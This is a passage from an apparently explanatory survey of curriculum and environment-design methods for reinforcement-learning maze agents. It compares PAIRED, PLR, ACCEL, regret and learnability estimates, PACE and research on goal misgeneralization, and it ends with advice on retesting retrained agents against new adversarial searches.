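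3. The estimated regret is the antagonist's best score minus the protagonist's average score.
4. Reinforcement learning updates the designer and the antagonist to raise this number and the protagonist to lower it.

If neither agent can solve the maze, both score zero and the designer gets no reward. Dennis and colleagues found that the mazes became steadily more complex as the protagonist improved. The protagonist solved new, hand-made mazes more often than agents given random or minimax training.

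The accuracy of the regret estimate depends on how well the antagonist performs. For example, if both agents have the same bad habit, the protagonist might reach the goal in 2% of episodes in a nearly empty maze and the antagonist in 5%. If the antagonist plays four episodes, its probability of succeeding at least once is 1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.19, so the estimated regret averages about 0.17. The true regret is 0.98. In the hard maze from the table, an antagonist with a success rate of 0.5 would give an estimate of 0.94 − 0.3 = 0.64, so the designer would choose that maze instead. PAIRED is therefore most likely to underrate failures that transfer between agents, and Ruderman and colleagues found that their agents' failures did transfer. The antagonist may eventually learn to cross the nearly empty maze, but only if the designer keeps building mazes like it.

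In *PACE*, Yuan, Yin and colleagues (2026) mention two practical difficulties. Several agents need a lot of computing time, and the protagonist may forget how to solve mazes that no longer appear. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) says that designers trained by reinforcement learning also struggle to keep their mazes varied. Simpler methods that store and replay mazes still tend to do better.

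### Replaying and editing mazes

Prioritised level replay (PLR) draws mazes from an ordinary random generator instead of a designer network, runs the agent in them, and stores those that score highest on some measure of usefulness. Training then alternates between testing new mazes and replaying stored ones, with some preference for those the agent hasn't played for a while. In a variant called robust PLR, the agent learns only from the replayed mazes.

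ACCEL makes small random edits to stored mazes that scored highly, and keeps the edited mazes that also score highly. This resembles the local search described earlier, except that the agent keeps learning while the mazes change. PLR can only store mazes that the generator produces, whereas ACCEL can gradually move away from them through repeated edits.

Both methods usually estimate regret from the agent's own episodes. Positive value loss (PVL) is the average over all steps of

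max(Aₜ, 0),

where the advantage Aₜ measures how much better the episode went from step t onwards than the critic had predicted. Maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC) is the average of

R_max − V(sₜ),

where R_max is the highest return the agent has ever achieved in that maze and V(sₜ) is the critic's prediction. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) notes that PVL is highly biased because it depends on the agent's current policy, which may be poor. The best return in MaxMC doesn't have this weakness.

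Both estimates are too low when the agent fails in a maze where the critic predicted success. Suppose that in the nearly empty maze, the critic predicts a return of 0.9 throughout because the view resembles mazes that the agent solves easily. In a failed episode, every step turns out worse than predicted, so every advantage is negative and PVL is zero. MaxMC is 0 − 0.9 = −0.9 until the agent first reaches the goal, and 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 afterwards. MaxMC approaches the true regret of 0.98 only once the critic has learned to predict failure in this maze, and by then the program may have dropped the maze from its store.

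Mead and colleagues make the same criticism in general terms. PVL favors mazes where the agent did better than expected, although in a challenging maze it would more often do worse. MaxMC needs at least one good episode, which is unlikely in the hardest mazes.

### Mazes that the agent sometimes solves

In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) measured how inaccurate these estimates are in practice. They used JaxNav, a simulation in which a robot navigates by laser distance readings, and collected 2,500 levels spread evenly over success rates from 0 to 1. A good measure should give high scores to levels that the agent solves sometimes but not always. MaxMC did not correlate with this property, and correlated slightly with the success rate itself. PVL correlated weakly with the property, but varied so much that many levels the agent had already mastered also got high scores.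 Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the critic predicts poorly because the robot sees so little of its surroundings, and that this causes the problem.

They propose to measure what they want directly. If the agent solves a level with probability p, its learnability is

p(1 − p).

A level's learnability is the agent's chance of a successful episode to learn from, multiplied by its room for improvement. Sampling for learnability regularly tests a batch of random levels, 5,000 by default, and stores the 1,000 with the highest learnability. Half of the training levels come from this store and half from the random generator. The method outperformed random selection, PLR and ACCEL in four navigation environments. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) uses the same measure to choose training levels.

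Learnability and regret differ most on catastrophic failures. The hard maze in the table has a learnability of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 and the easy one 0.95 × 0.05 ≈ 0.05. The nearly empty maze, where the agent succeeds 2% of the time, has the lowest learnability of the three, 0.02 × 0.98 ≈ 0.02, but by far the highest regret. This ranking makes sense for fast learning, because an agent that almost never succeeds has little to learn from. But a developer who wants to remove rare, near-total failures can't rely on a measure that ranks them last. Learnability favors mazes where the agent fails about half the time, so the agent would have to unlearn the habit behind the near-total failures in those mazes, and the improvement would have to carry over to mazes like the nearly empty one.

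Rutherford and colleagues also changed how such agents are tested. The usual test is a small set of hand-made mazes, which they call arbitrary. They instead draw 10,000 random solvable levels, run the agent for 10 episodes in each, and select the few per cent where it does worst. They then run the agent again in those levels and report the new average, because the first scores there are low partly by chance. Their method did significantly better than the others on this test too.

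This is a much stricter test than an average over all levels, but it still samples mazes at random, so it would almost certainly miss failures that occur in only one maze in a million.

### Better estimates, and a limit of regret itself

Mead and colleagues still use regret as the target but estimate it differently. Their measure, maximised negative advantage (MNA), compares what the agent achieved with the critic's highest rating of any position it reached during the episode. If a position is rated 0.9 and the episode still ends in failure, the agent probably could have done better. In a maze without random events, and with a perfect critic, MNA is a lower bound on the true regret.

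For the nearly empty maze, MNA can reach about 0.9 where PVL is zero. But a critic can also be too optimistic about a maze that has no solution, so Mead and colleagues set the score to zero whenever the agent has never solved the maze. An agent with a 2% success rate has a 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82 probability of failing all of 10 episodes, so this rule would usually discard the maze that matters most here. A path check could replace the rule in a plain maze, though Mead and colleagues note that determining whether a level has a solution is often intractable in complex environments.

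MNA was tested in mazes with a key and a locked door. Only a small share of random layouts require the agent to use them. PLR did extremely poorly with the older estimates and far better with MNA. Sampling for learnability did poorly, perhaps because it considers only whether an episode succeeded. The best results came from a new kind of designer, DEGen, which builds each part of the maze only when the agent first looks at it. The designer can then receive a reward for each part instead of one for the whole maze. DEGen's lead widened as the training mazes grew from 13 by 13 cells to 17 by 17 and 21 by 21, but training took about four times as long as with PLR or ACCEL.

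Yuan and colleagues abandon regret altogether. PACE lets the agent learn from one level on a trial basis, measures how far its weights move, and then discards the trial update. For a small step of size α along the gradient g, the weights change by Δθ = αg, and the expected improvement is roughly

g · Δθ = ‖Δθ‖² / α,

so a larger change should mean more progress. Yuan and colleagues present this as motivation and not as an exact account, since it assumes a single ideal step. One weakness is that random noise also moves the weights. If every episode fails while the critic keeps predicting success, each update may be large even though the updates mostly cancel out over time.

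In unfamiliar grid mazes, PACE reached an interquartile mean of 0.964, against 0.808 for the best earlier method. An interquartile mean leaves out the lowest and highest quarters of the results, so it does not reflect the worst cases. PACE's average shortfall from a perfect score was 0.172. If both figures summarise the same scores between 0 and 1, its overall mean was 0.828 and its lowest quarter must have averaged about 0.4. That is probably still an improvement, because the same calculation puts the earlier method's lowest quarter between 0.19 and 0.38.

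Training on the environments with the highest regret can fail even when regret is known exactly. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2024) shows this with T-shaped mazes in which the agent can't see which arm holds the goal. A correct choice earns +1 and a wrong one −1. The agent can only guess, so it averages 0, while a policy that happened to know the answer would earn 1. Regret therefore stays at 1 however long the agent trains. When the designer could choose between these and ordinary mazes, robust PLR with exact regret trained almost exclusively on T-mazes, and the agent did poorly in ordinary ones. The paper's method, ReMiDi, improved the results in ordinary mazes.

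A maze agent with a first-person view faces the same problem when it must guess which corridor to search first. Its regret, measured against a policy that knows the layout, then reflects unlucky guesses as well as flaws in its own policy.

### Regret and wrong goals

Agents that go to the wrong place and agents that get lost need different training mazes, but a designer that maximises regret can in principle find both kinds. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove two theorems about this in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They call a maze "distinguishing" if an agent can follow the wrong goal perfectly there and still lose more than some amount C of the intended reward. An example is a maze with the cheese far from its usual corner.

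The first theorem concerns ordinary training. Let α be the share of distinguishing mazes in training, β their share in later use, and ε the margin by which training may fall short of the best possible average. If α is no larger than ε, some policy that follows the wrong goal everywhere still counts as successfully trained, and in later use it falls short by more than βC on average. With α = ε = 0.01, β = 0.5 and C = 0.9, this policy loses at most 0.01 on average in training but more than 0.45 in later use.

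The second theorem guarantees that a policy within ε of the minimax regret optimum falls short by at most ε in any mix of mazes. An agent that sees the whole maze could in principle act perfectly in every one, so the lowest achievable maximum regret is zero. A policy within ε of that has regret of at most ε in each maze, and therefore on average, however rare the distinguishing mazes were in training. For an agent with a limited view, the bound has to allow for regret that no policy could avoid, as in the T-mazes.

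Abdel Sadek and colleagues then trained agents in three grid worlds, varying the share of distinguishing mazes from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. The last column shows roughly how large that share had to be for training on random mazes to produce the intended behaviour.

| Task | Intended goal | Wrong goal | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | 10% |
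| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests, each of which uses up a key | Collect more keys than needed | 10% |

Regret-based methods needed fewer distinguishing mazes in most cases. With the cheese in the corner, robust PLR and ACCEL both produced the intended behaviour when 1% of the generated mazes were distinguishing, and some versions did so at lower shares. They achieved this by replaying distinguishing mazes far more often than the generator produced them. The most reliable combination was ACCEL with the exact best score for each maze, calculated by a graph algorithm. It was robust in all three tasks at every nonzero share tested.

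Without the exact score, the researchers estimated regret as the best return the agent had ever achieved in a maze minus its current average return. In keys and chests, ACCEL with this estimate did worse than random training. The agent rarely opened many chests by chance in mazes where chests were scarce, so its best return there was far below what was possible. This made the estimated regret small, and ACCEL's edited copies filled the store with other mazes.

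So the guarantee holds for an ideal optimiser, but the actual methods often failed to achieve it when distinguishing mazes were very rare. The result also depends on which mazes the designer can build. In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits could not turn an ordinary maze into a distinguishing one. When the researchers allowed such edits, ACCEL could prevent the agent from learning the wrong goal even if the generator never produced a distinguishing maze. By the same logic, a designer that can't create loops in a maze will never train an agent to stop following walls.

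### Whether a retrained agent withstands a new search

Testing a remedy properly requires freezing the retrained agent and searching again for environments in which it fails. Developers of these training methods usually test them in other ways. Dennis and colleagues and Mead and colleagues used hand-made mazes, Rutherford and colleagues used the worst cases from a random sample, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues used random distinguishing mazes. These tests can show that one agent is better than another, but not that a determined search would find no failures.

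The results of searches against strengthened agents are not encouraging. Bhatt and colleagues' agent had trained with ACCEL, and a quality-diversity search still found a nearly empty maze in which it got stuck. That agent had not trained on the results of the same kind of search, so it may not be a fair test of training on found failures. The Go programs had trained on the attack that had beaten them, but new adversaries still beat them. The retrained racing agents crashed in 4% of ordinary episodes, so their failures could be found without a search.

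If a new search finds no failures in the retrained agent, the tester should check that the same search succeeds against the old agent. Suppose it finds a near-total failure in 19 of 20 attempts against the old agent and in none of 20 against the new one. The tester can then be 95% confident that the search's success rate against the new agent is below 14%, because 0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05. This result applies only to that search and that budget. A search that also moves the goal, or starts from the mazes where the old agent failed, might still succeed.

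The amount of searching needed to find a failure is a useful measure of progress. If a near-total failure took 20 search rounds to find before retraining and takes 200 afterwards, training has removed the failures that were easiest to find. If it still takes 20 and the new maze differs from the old one by two walls, the agent has probably memorized the old maze.
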